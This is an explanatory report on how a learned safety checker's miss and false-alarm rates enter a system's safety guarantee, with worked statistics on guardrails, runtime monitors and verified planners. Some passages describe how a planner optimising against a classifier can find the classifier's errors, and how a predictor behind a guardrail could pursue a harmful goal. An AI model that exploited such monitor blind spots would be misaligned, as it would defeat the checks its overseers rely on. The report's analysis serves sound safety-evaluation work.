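# How a learned checker's error rate enters a system's safety guarantee

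## What a learned checker is and how it can be wrong

A learned checker is a trained model whose verdict, pass or flag, stands in for a safety property that has no exact definition. Examples include a classifier that screens a chatbot's answers for harm and a pedestrian detector in a self-driving car. To prove a system safe, engineers normally write down an exact property, such as "two trains never occupy the same stretch of track", and show mathematically that the system satisfies it. When a trained model replaces the written property, the proof covers the model's verdicts, so the model's mistakes carry over into the safety guarantee. Statisticians, verification researchers and safety engineers have each developed ways to measure those mistakes and use them to calculate a probability that the whole system is safe.

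Almost anyone can look at a camera image and tell whether a pedestrian is ahead, but nobody can write that judgement as a formula over the image's pixels. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that a physicist could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm, but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. "This answer is harmful" is even harder to write as a formula, because people disagree about which answers are harmful. So developers collect examples, ask people to label them, and train a model to reproduce the labels.

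The true property, meaning the one people care about, then exists only in the reference labels, which may come from expert judgement or from a simulator's record of where the pedestrian stood. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) describes classifiers in formal logic, but a formula for "this image shows a panda" has no mathematical implementation. The paper therefore gives each input two labels, one from an oracle (in practice, a human) and one from the classifier, and expresses the classifier's quality as a conditional probability. For example, the logic allows the formula "given that the human label is 'violation', the classifier answers 'flag' with probability above 0.95", even though the human's labelling is a black box. Checking whether the formula is true requires data, because the logic provides no way to do it. The resulting error rate measures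 only disagreement with the labellers, so it does not reveal whether they are wrong about some kind of case.

### Filter, specification or sensor

The simplest arrangement is a runtime filter. A chatbot drafts an answer, the checker classifies it, and the user sees it only if it passes. Developers can put the same kind of filter in front of an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes neural guardrails, which depend on a language model's output, from symbolic ones, which enforce a written rule. It concludes that neural guardrails make bad actions less likely but cannot guarantee their absence. That is right about absolute guarantees, but developers could still make the weaker claim that bad actions get through with at most some stated probability. Where there is no written rule to enforce, they can make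 only the weaker claim.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that computes an upper bound on the probability that an agent violates its policy. The policies are written in Datalog, a logic language of facts and rules, but some of the facts come from detectors (for personal information, say) that fail with some probability on each call. The bound holds however the detectors' failures correlate. Correlation can matter a great deal. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of leaks, and a leak gets out only if both miss it. Then 0.25% of leaks get out if the failures are independent, but 5% do if both detectors miss the same leaks.

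A learned checker can also define the property that a verifier proves. A verifier is a program that proves statements about every behaviour a model of the system allows. Given a planning system and a trained harm classifier, it might prove that the classifier would pass every plan the system can output. This proof can be correct even if the system outputs harmful plans, because the classifier may wrongly pass them. If the planner searches for plans the classifier will pass, it may also find the classifier's errors more often than chance would, and an error rate measured on ordinary plans would then be too low for the plans it outputs.

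In a verified control loop, the checker is a sensor. The safety property may be easy to state, such as that a car never touches a pedestrian. A few lines of code can test this in a simulator, which stores the position of every object. On the road, the car has only a camera and a learned detector, whose verdict ("pass" means the road is clear) goes to the controller that brakes. Verification has to cover the whole loop, including wrong verdicts. Missing a pedestrian once at fifty metres may do no harm if the detector gets it right at forty-five, but several misses in a row on the same pedestrian can lead to a collision.

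### The error rates, on 10,000 cases

A case is one input on which the checker gives a verdict, such as one answer or one camera frame. A violation is a case in which the true property fails, whatever the verdict; all other cases are acceptable. Suppose reference labels exist for 10,000 cases, and the checker's verdicts fall out like this:

| | Checker flags | Checker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
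| Violation | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,170 | 8,830 | 10,000 |

Four rates describe the table.

- The violation rate is the share of all cases that are violations, before any filtering: 200 / 10,000 = 2%.
- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the probability that the checker passes a case, given that the case is a violation: 10 / 200 = 5%.
- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the probability that the checker flags a case, given that the case is acceptable: 980 / 9,800 = 10%.
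- The false omission rate is the share of violations among the cases that the checker passes: 10 / 8,830, or about 0.11%.

The miss rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the same ten missed violations. The miss rate divides them by the number of violations, and the false omission rate divides them by the number of passed answers. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that 99.9% of the answers this checker passes are fine, even though it lets through one violation in twenty.

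The false omission rate also depends on how common violations are. If v is the violation rate, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the false omission rate is vm / (vm + (1 − v)(1 − f)). If v rises from 2% to 20% while m and f stay the same, the false omission rate rises from 0.11% to about 1.4%. Overall accuracy is an even worse summary. At the 2% violation rate, this checker is right on 90.1% of cases, but a checker that passed everything would be right on 98% and catch no violations.

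Most checkers produce a score, and whoever deploys them sets the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, quantifies this trade-off for the textbook case in which the scores of violations and of acceptable cases follow two bell curves of equal width. At miss rate m, the best possible checker passes a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + Δ) of the acceptable cases, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Δ is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The error rates of the checker in the table correspond to Δ ≈ 2.93. Lowering its miss rate from 5% to 1% raises its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 27%, and lowering the miss rate to 0.1% raises the false-alarm rate to about 57%.

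Scrivens uses this trade-off to argue that classifiers are the wrong tool for a system that repeatedly modifies itself behind a safety gate. If the gate's miss rate at step n shrinks like 1/nᵖ with p above 1, so that total risk stays finite, then the expected number of good modifications it accepts is also finite. Scrivens concedes that this result can fail for some slower schedules. Over a million steps with a total risk budget of 1, Scrivens calculates about 87 acceptances for the best classifier and about 500,000 for a gate that requires a proof. The figure of 87 depends heavily on how well the classifier separates good from bad. It corresponds to Δ = 1, and at the table's 2.93 the same formula gives about 34,000. The gate that requires a proof has a miss rate of zero by definition, but it needs a property that can be proved, and there is no such property for "harmful".

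### Two probabilities in one guarantee

Testers can only estimate a checker's miss rate, using a calibration set of labelled cases that the developers kept out of training. Because the set is finite, the estimate can differ from the true rate. If the true miss rate is 5%, a sample of 200 violations will contain ten misses on average, but six or fifteen would not be unusual. Careful claims are therefore nested guarantees of the form "with confidence 1−α over the data collected, the system is safe with probability at least 1−β".

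Take α = 5% and β = 0.1%. The bound states that at most one in a thousand future cases ends in a violation. The 5% limits the chance that an unlucky calibration set produces a false bound. If a hundred teams each collected a fresh set from the same source and computed a bound by the same method, on average no more than five would get a false one. A team cannot tell from its own data whether it is one of the five. If it is, its bound stays false for as long as it relies on that calibration set and conditions stay the same.

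The two numbers are more useful when kept separate. Their sum gives a chance of at most 5.1% that the next case ends in a violation, accounting for chance in both the calibration data and the case itself. This bound is valid but nearly useless, because it treats an unlucky calibration set as if every case would then fail. Keeping the numbers separate also makes it clear what more calibration data can improve. It can raise confidence in the same bound, but it does not change the system's real failure rate.

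Some safety arguments use a probability over the randomness of training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) concerns an AI predictor behind a guardrail. The predictor can pursue a harmful goal only if its harm estimate falls below a threshold on the queries that make the goal possible. The paper's central theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, multiplied by a factor for how much the training process can raise that fraction. This probability is different from the rate at which a particular predictor, once in use, gives wrong estimates of harm.

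### What ties past cases to future ones

An error rate from old cases helps predict errors on new ones only if the two are related. The usual assumption is independent sampling, which means that every case, old or new, is a separate draw from one fixed distribution, and no draw affects another. Consecutive video frames are not independent. Ten thousand of them from one rainy afternoon show the same few streets and pedestrians, so they provide far less evidence than ten thousand frames from different drives.

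Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, requiring only that reordering the calibration and future cases would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, and so do some dependent ones. For example, cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, although an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely. If a new case is exchangeable with n calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the joint ranking, ties aside, however bad the model is. Calibrating on January's traffic and deploying in July breaks the assumption, because reordering the cases would then change their joint distribution.

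Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, while the true label of any given input stays the same. A pedestrian detector that moves from day driving to night driving receives more dark images, but whether a particular image contains a pedestrian does not change. The miss rate can still change a lot. Suppose 90% of the violations in calibration were daytime cases, with a miss rate of 2%, and the other 10% were night cases, with a miss rate of 32%. The overall miss rate is then 5%, as in the table. If day and night violations are equally common in deployment, the same checker has a miss rate of 17%. Revising a content policy is a different problem because it changes the labels, so an answer that was acceptable last month can be a violation now.

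### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) named and set out the research programme in AI safety where the question of learned specifications comes up most directly. The goal is to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, which requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The specification, also mathematical, describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

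Learned checkers can be part of a safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety by level, and level 4 uses neural predicates, which are trained networks that stand for concepts nobody has defined in symbols. They discuss the problems with learned specifications and how empirical claims depend on new inputs resembling earlier ones. They also allow a probability distribution over specifications instead of a single one, so that the calculation includes uncertainty about what counts as acceptable. This helps only with uncertainty the designers thought to represent. If every candidate specification accepts the same harmful plan, the distribution will not reveal the harm.

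The idea spread in 2025, when *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed "guaranteed safety by design" as one, including systems guaranteed to meet their specification only with a given probability. In February 2026, the position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* argued for agents that learn a predictive model of their environment together with a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse. It cited earlier work in which the error of such abstractions can be measured. That error concerns the world model, and a checker's mistakes about what is acceptable would be a further source of error.

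The largest practical test has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme funds theory teams to work on probabilistic specifications and proof certificates, among other things. Late in 2025 Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled the phase that would have developed specialised AI to use these tools. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general frontier models to acquire many of the needed capabilities anyway. In May 2026 Ammann, by then programme director, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved from machine learning to mathematical tooling. Ammann also thought international consensus was less likely than before on "gatekeepers", verified frameworks through which all powerful AI would have to be deployed.

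Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must audit those carefully. An auditor can read a written specification but can learn very little from the weights of a neural predicate, so the audit has to rely mostly on measured error rates. The programme is starting with cybersecurity, where many properties have exact definitions, so its first results may provide little evidence about learned specifications.

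## From the checker's miss rate to the system's violation rate

A safety guarantee has to describe the whole system, so the checker's miss rate must be converted into the system's violation rate. For a single decision, this takes a few lines of algebra. The usual mistake is to measure the miss rate on one system's violations and apply it to another system, whose violations may be harder to catch. Below, π is the violation rate (v in the formula above), m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

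### A filter on a fixed source

Suppose a chatbot drafts one answer per request, and the checker either releases the draft or replaces it with a refusal. The draft is a violation with probability π, and the checker passes a violating draft with probability m, so the system releases a violation with probability πm per request. With the earlier numbers, that is 2% × 5% = 0.1%, or an average of ten violations in 10,000 requests. The false-alarm rate does not affect this probability, because refusing a good answer releases no violation.

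The false omission rate is the share of released answers that are violations, about 0.11% in the earlier table. It is slightly higher than the 0.1% rate per request because the 1,170 refusals count as safe requests in the per-request rate but are excluded from the false omission rate. The gap grows as the checker refuses more acceptable drafts. If it refused 99% of them, the system would still release violations on 0.1% of requests, but about 9% of the answers that users saw would be violations.

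Engineers who build runtime monitors for vehicles and aircraft use different names for the same quantities. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) divides the hazard of an unmonitored system into the part the monitor removes, called the safety gain, and the part that remains, called the residual hazard. If all violations count equally, the safety gain is π(1 − m) and the residual hazard is πm. The paper measures lost availability separately. In a test on vision-based aircraft landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that several monitors together correctly rejected about 50% of the error sources, with an availability loss of about 0.3. Catching half the violations only halves the violation rate, so most of the safety would have to come from a low π.

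### Drawing again after a flag

Many systems respond to a flag by drawing new answers until one passes, rather than refusing. If all requests had the same error rates, each user would receive a violation with probability 0.11%, however many draws it took. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this point about code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*: when a language model rewrites programs until they pass a set of unit tests, more attempts cannot reduce the share of wrong programs among those that pass. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) states the same limit for language models that check each other's solutions.

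Redrawing leads to more violations than the pooled figure suggests, because some requests are more likely than others to produce them. Suppose 2.5% of requests are difficult and produce a violation 80% of the time, while the rest never do. The overall violation rate is still 2%. On a difficult request, the share of violations among passing drafts is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.18), or about 18%. If the system redraws until a draft passes, it releases an answer to every difficult request, and 18% of those answers are violations. That is 0.45% of all requests, more than four times the rate when the system refuses if the first draft fails.

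*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same effect for mathematical problems: the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues also ran tests in which they penalized each wrong program that passed. On a standard set of programming tasks, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing cost nothing. A designer can limit the harm by capping the number of attempts and having the system refuse if none passes.

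### The miss rate belongs to the checker and its source

The checker's miss rate m depends on which violations the system produces, so a value measured on one version of the system may not hold for the next. For this reason, *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes as "illusory" the solution of measuring m once and then measuring only π for each new version to calculate the product πm.

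They tested it in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used laser range data to trigger emergency braking. The monitor was hand-written software, so the problem can arise without a learned checker. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the same drives with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so that it could prevent crashes but not cause them.

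With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed less often than the second without the monitor (0.51 against 0.69 times per kilometre) but more often with it (0.204 against 0.1725). The monitor prevented 75% of the second version's crashes but only 60% of the fifth's, because training had removed many of the crashes it could prevent and a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for it. Someone who reused the second version's miss rate would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version across all traffic levels, but the simulation gave 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues stress that the simulated car was unrealistically unsafe, and they present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is.

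Unit tests show a similar pattern. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 language models on one set of programming tasks, using a larger hidden test suite to judge which programs were correct. The ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. In this literature a "positive" is an accepted program, so Iyengar's "false-positive rate" is what this report calls the miss rate.

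Iyengar presents the result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who had reported that weaker models produce more false positives. But the two papers measure different rates. Stroebl and colleagues counted wrong programs as a share of those that passed, which is the false omission rate. Both findings can be true. Suppose the weak model is wrong 90% of the time and the strong one 10% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program. Wrong programs then make up about 12% of the weak model's passes and about 3% of the strong model's. Yet 3.1% of all the programs the strong model drafts are wrong and still pass, compared with 1.35% for the weak model, because the strong model's mistakes are much harder to catch.

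If the checker gives a score, resetting its threshold may repair part of this shift. Iyengar found that, with a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models let through more of the stronger generator's wrong answers. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the number fell to nine, which is what chance would give. Pass/fail tests have no threshold to reset, and both kinds of checker require someone to collect labels for the new generator's outputs.

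Doctors know the problem as the spectrum effect. A test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, is one minus its miss rate. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) write in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity where the disease is rarer. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces some of the confusion to the usual definition of sensitivity, which mentions "individuals who have" the disease without specifying the population they come from. A miss rate quoted for a learned checker is incomplete in the same way unless the testers also describe the system whose violations they used.

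### A low flag rate as evidence

Testers can also use a checker to define the property they verify statistically. They sample the system's outputs, count flags, and conclude that the checker flags at most a share β of all outputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds of this kind for a language model's answers to a fixed prompt. The paper assumes a "safety oracle" that labels each answer harmful or harmless, and it allows a trained classifier in that role. With a classifier, the bound applies to how often the classifier flags an answer and doesn't include the harmful answers it misses.

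To bring them in, split the flags into two kinds. A share π(1 − m) of all outputs are violations that the checker catches, and a share (1 − π)f are false alarms, so

flag rate = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same identity, with f measured too, to test a model's true failure rate from a judge's flag counts. If f is unknown, it is enough that false alarms can only add flags. Then π(1 − m) cannot exceed β, and therefore

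π ≤ β / (1 − m).

For β = 0.1% and m = 5%, the bound is 0.105%. In a million outputs, the checker flags at most 1,000. If it catches 95% of violations, there are at most about 1,053 in total. A 5% miss rate therefore raises the bound only slightly, but large miss rates raise it a lot. The bound is 0.2% at m = 50%, 10% at m = 99%, and 100% at m = 99.9%, where it no longer rules out any violation rate.

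The example's flag rate of 0.1% is inconsistent with the error rates in the earlier table. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the checker would flag about 10% of the outputs of even a perfectly safe system. If testers do observe 0.1% with the same checker and threshold, its false-alarm rate on this system's outputs must be roughly 0.1% or less, a hundred times lower than in calibration. The system's outputs are evidently very different from the calibration cases, so there is little reason to think that the miss rate stayed at 5%.

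### A system that the checker never flags

Suppose a verifier proves that the checker would pass every output the system can produce. The flag rate is then exactly zero, and the formula appears to give π ≤ 0 / 0.95 = 0. This would mean that the system is perfectly safe, even though the checker is known to miss one violation in twenty.

The error is in applying the 0.95 to this system. The 5% miss rate behind it was measured on 200 violations from another source, of which the checker flagged 190. If the checker passes everything the system produces, it also passes every violation, so its miss rate on this system is 1, provided there are any violations. The bound becomes 0/0, which sets no limit. The identity for the flag rate is still correct, but with a flag rate of zero it implies only that π(1 − m) = 0, so either there are no violations or the checker misses all of them. The proof rules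 out only outputs the checker would flag, so the system could still produce violations like the ten the checker missed.

The same proof can hold for planners with very different violation rates. Suppose the 10,000 cases in the earlier table are plans that a planning system could choose, and verification restricts the planner to the 8,830 that pass. If the planner picks among them at random, 0.11% of its choices are violations. If one of the ten bad plans among them scores highest on the planner's objective, the planner may pick that plan every time, and the violation rate is 100%.

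Limiting the number of plans the system considers bounds its violation rate. Suppose the planner draws N plans independently from the source in the table, discards those that the checker flags, and picks the one it ranks highest from the rest. It can pick a violation only if the checker missed a violation among the N draws, which has probability at most N × 0.1%. This bound is 1% for ten draws, but it reaches 100% for a thousand and is then useless.

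The true rate may be far below this bound, since it depends on whether the candidates the planner ranks highest tend to be ones the checker misses. Iyengar's results on picking the candidate with the highest checker score are mixed. On a set of mathematics problems, this method was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that language-model judges had accepted. On difficult science questions, it was correct about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% from a single judge's verdict.

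A previously measured miss rate can still be useful when the learned part of the property concerns the system's input instead of its output. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, verify properties such as "if the specification network detects a stop sign, the driving network brakes", where the specification network is a separately trained sign detector. After a successful proof, the car can fail to brake for a sign only in images where the detector misses the sign. If 2% of images show a stop sign and the detector misses 5% of those, failures occur in at most 0.1% of images. This calculation assumes that the way the car drives does not affect which images contain signs, which is only approximately true on the road.

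Xie and colleagues advise training the detector on different data from the driving network, to avoid systematic errors. As with the two leak detectors earlier, the failure rate is much lower if the two networks' mistakes are independent, and reaches the full 0.1% if both fail on the same signs.

For a property of outputs, such as harm, the sound option is to measure the false omission rate on fresh outputs of the final system. Testers freeze the system, draw a random sample of what it releases, and have people label it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calculates an upper confidence bound this way, from the number of failures among the cases its procedure selects. When the checker never flags anything, all outputs pass, so the false omission rate is the system's violation rate, and the calculation doesn't use the proof. The proof may still have been useful. In the random-choice example,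 restricting the planner to plans that pass lowered the violation rate from 2% to 0.11%, though testers can confirm that reduction only with the new labels.

To support a bound of 0.1% with 95% confidence, testers need those labels for 2,995 independent outputs, with no violations among them. A system whose true rate is 0.11% would produce about three violations in a sample of that size, which would support a bound of only about 0.26%. The sample must also be new, because labelled outputs are no longer a fair test once developers have used them to tune the planner. Testers must repeat the process after any later change to the system. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) attaches the same condition to its certificates for safety judges, which hold for one fixed generator and one distribution of prompts and need recomputing if a deployment change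 alters either.

### Adding confidence errors

So far the algebra has treated β and m as known. In practice each is an upper bound computed from a finite sample, which has some chance of being wrong. The final claim holds if both bounds hold. If the bound on the flag rate fails with probability at most α₁ and the bound on the miss rate fails with probability at most α₂, then by the union bound the probability that at least one fails is at most α₁ + α₂. Both therefore hold with probability at least 1 − α₁ − α₂.

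Suppose testers establish, each with 97.5% confidence, that the flag rate is at most 0.1% and the miss rate m is at most 9%. (Ten misses in 200 violations support roughly that limit on m.) They can then claim with 95% confidence that π is at most 0.1% / 0.91, or about 0.11%. The rule holds whether or not the two samples are independent, and independence would raise the confidence only to 0.975 × 0.975, or 95.06%.

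Combining separate bounds can still give a looser result than necessary, because it allows for every rate being underestimated at once. With the 10,000 cases in the table, multiplying separate 97.5% upper bounds on π and m gives an upper bound of about 0.21% on released violations per request. Counting the ten released violations directly gives a bound of about 0.17% at the same overall confidence. Separate bounds are useful mainly when the two rates come from different data, such as a large unlabelled log and a small labelled set.

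The union bound also covers choosing among checkers. A developer who tries twenty prompts for a language-model judge and keeps the one with the best bound will tend to pick one that did well on the calibration set partly by chance. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) handles this by dividing the allowed probability of a wrong bound by the number of candidate prompts. With twenty candidates and a total of 5%, each bound has to hold with 99.75% confidence. The developer can then pick any of the prompts, and its bound will still hold with at least 95% confidence.

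### What each formula assumes

| Quantity | What it gives | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| πm | Violations released per request | π and m describe the source that the checker will filter; one draft per request; a flag always blocks release |
| πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)) | Share of violations among released cases | The same, and f from the same source |
| β / (1 − m) | Upper limit on π | β limits the flag rate on this system's outputs; m is the miss rate on this system's own violations and is below 1 |
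| False omission rate on fresh outputs | Share of violations among what the final system releases | A random labelled sample from the frozen system; the same mix of requests in use |
| α₁ + α₂ + … | Chance that at least one bound is false | Each bound is valid alone; the sum includes every candidate considered |

All these quantities also depend on the reference labels. If the labellers overlooked five violations among the passed cases in the table, the system releases 15 violations per 10,000 requests instead of 10, and no calculation on the recorded labels will reveal the difference.

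The formulas for π, m and f do not require cases to be independent. If violations arrive in clusters, for example because many users ask about the same news event, the long-run average is still πm per request. But dependence affects how much a sample of a given size reveals about m, and how likely a long run of decisions is to contain no violations.

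## Measuring the miss rate on held-out data

The 5% miss rate in the running example is an estimate from 10 misses in 200 violations. The true rate could easily be higher, so a safety calculation needs an upper limit on the rate that holds with a stated confidence.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

If the violations are independent draws and the checker misses each with probability m, the number of misses among n violations follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson method finds the value of m at which a result as good as the observed one, k misses or fewer, would have a probability of exactly 5%:

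Σ C(n, i) mⁱ (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i = 0, …, k.

That value is the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is about 8.3% for 10 misses in 200 violations. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end and runs from 2.4% to 9.0% here. Its upper end is the 9% limit used in the previous section. Whatever the true miss rate is, the one-sided bound falls below it at most 5% of the time.

With zero misses, only one term of the sum remains. The equation becomes (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so

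m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A test on 299 violations with no misses therefore supports a bound of 1%, and 2,995 violations support 0.1%. If the checker misses one violation, the 1% bound needs 473 of them, and if it misses two, 628.

To pass reliably, a checker needs a true miss rate well below the bound. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 violations. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

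Only violations count towards n. If testers label 10,000 random cases, 200 of them are violations and the checker catches them all, the bound on the miss rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. The smaller figure of 3/10,000, or 0.03%, is a bound on πm, the share of all cases that are missed violations. At a violation rate of 2%, testers would need to label about 150,000 random cases to collect 2,995 violations.

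Quicker formulas can be inaccurate when misses are rare. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution has zero width when there are no misses, which would imply that the miss rate is exactly zero. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017) used the Wilson interval, which is more accurate at extreme rates but is still an approximation. For zero misses in 299, a one-sided 95% Wilson limit is about 0.9%. A checker with a miss rate just above that would have no misses in 6.8% of such tests, so the limit would be too low more often than the 5% it is supposed to allow.

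### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

Most of the same researchers switched to Clopper-Pearson a year later and added a test that doesn't need a fixed sample size. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018), Phan, Paoletti and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a system could reach an unsafe state within a set time. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with switches between modes, as a cruise controller does when it moves from one braking level to another. The reference labels came from a simulator or a reachability solver, so new test cases were easy to generate.

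They wanted to certify that false negatives made up at most 0.2% of all test states and that accuracy was at least 99.7%. No practical test can distinguish a rate of 0.201% from one of 0.199%, so they set an indifference region of 0.1 percentage points on either side of each target. The false-negative test therefore compared the hypothesis that the rate was at least 0.3% with the hypothesis that it was at most 0.1%.

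After each new state, the test updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at a rate of 0.1% divided by their probability at 0.3%. It certifies the network if the ratio reaches 99, rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/99, and otherwise draws another state. These limits keep the chance of each kind of wrong decision to about 1% if the true rate is outside the indifference region. If the true rate is inside the region, the test may either certify or reject the network.

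Each state without a false negative multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.997, or about 1.002, and each false negative divides it by three. A network with no false negatives therefore needs about 2,293 states to pass the test, and each false negative adds roughly 550 more. Phan and colleagues report 2,300 states for three of their four systems and 2,900 for the fourth, which is consistent with a single false negative.

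One design, a network with three hidden layers and sigmoid activations, met both targets on all four systems. Only three of the 48 tests across all classifiers needed more than 10,000 states. The researchers left out two harder systems on which the networks were clearly below the target.

Their false-negative rate differs from the miss rate defined here because it divides missed violations by all states, not just by violations. About half the test states were violations, so a false-negative rate of 0.2% corresponds to a miss rate of about 0.4%. The test limits only the chance of certifying a network with a false-negative rate of 0.3% or worse, which corresponds to a miss rate of about 0.6% or worse.

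Testers can use a sequential test to decide whether a checker meets a target they chose beforehand, and they can reject a poor checker after a few hundred cases. A confidence interval gives them a number to use in a formula such as β / (1 − m). Phan and colleagues computed 99% Clopper-Pearson intervals on fixed sets of 10,000 states. For a pendulum controller with no false negatives in a balanced set, the upper limit on false negatives was 0.06% of all states, which corresponds to a miss rate of about 0.11%.

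Recomputing an ordinary confidence interval until it looks good makes false claims more likely. Suppose the true miss rate is just over 1%. A tester who checks 299 violations, and claims a miss rate of at most 1% if there are no misses, makes a false claim 5% of the time. If that test fails, the tester might extend the sample to 473 violations and allow one miss, then, if that fails too, to 628 and allow two. Each plan would be valid alone, but a tester who combines them this way makes a false claim about 9% of the time.

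### A monitor that caught 29 of 31 failures

Published detection rates often rest on very few violations. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a runtime monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. They required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures, a reported detection rate of 93.5%.

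The monitor is a hand-written rule, but the statistics are the same as for a learned checker. Two misses in 31 failures give a two-sided 95% interval for the miss rate of 0.8% to 21%, so the monitor could plausibly miss one failure in five. Even claiming 90% detection with one-sided 95% confidence would require 61 failures with no more than two misses.

Yang and Wang give a Clopper-Pearson interval for false alarms but not for misses, which matter more for safety. There were no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios, so the interval runs from 0 to 3.6%.

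In both missed cases, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The paper calls this a gap in the specification, not a failure of the monitor. The distinction doesn't matter for a safety guarantee, because the pedestrian went unrecognised and the monitor raised no alarm. The proposed fix, a rule that no true pedestrian may be labelled a statue, can be checked in a simulator but not by a car on the road.

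### What can make the bound wrong

Clopper-Pearson assumes that the developers fixed the checker, including its threshold, before anyone looked at the test results. Phan and colleagues lowered the threshold for one network from 0.5 to 0.06, and its measured false-negative rate fell to zero. A low enough threshold will do this for any classifier on any finite test set, even one that scores cases at random, but false alarms will rise. A team that compares many thresholds on the same data and reports the best trade-off will tend to pick one that happens to suit the sampled violations. Its bound will then be false more than 5% of the time. The team can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of violations and measuring the miss rate on another, or by fixing the threshold's rank among the scores in advance, as conformal calibration does.

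Reusing a test set causes the same problem as choosing among twenty judge prompts in the previous section. If twenty versions of a checker each have a true miss rate of 1% and their misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one catches all of the same 299 violations. Real versions share many of their mistakes, which lowers that chance. The union bound can correct for the choice only if the developers count every version they tried.

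Retraining a checker on the cases it missed in a test set makes that set unusable for measuring its miss rate. Phan and colleagues avoided this by searching for misses with a separate optimisation program, retraining on what it found, and measuring each new version on 10,000 randomly sampled states. For an engine controller, the false-negative rate fell from 0.33% to 0.15% over 150 rounds, although the search still found about 70 misses per round. Only the random sample can be used to estimate how common misses are, because the search looks specifically for them.

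Wrong reference labels can push the estimate in either direction. Suppose the labellers overlook 2% of violations, and the checker passes all of these because it was trained on the same people's labels. Testers could collect 2,995 recognised violations, see no misses and report a bound of 0.1%, while the true miss rate was as high as 2.1%. Collecting more labels from the same people would not reveal the overlooked violations.

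The opposite mistake, labelling acceptable cases as violations, inflates the apparent miss rate. Suppose labellers make this mistake on 0.5% of the acceptable cases in the table of 10,000. That adds 49 false violations. The checker correctly passes about 44 of them, but these are counted as misses, so the apparent miss rate rises from 5% to about 22%. When violations are rare, testers should have someone recheck every apparent miss, although this will not reveal violations that the first labellers overlooked.

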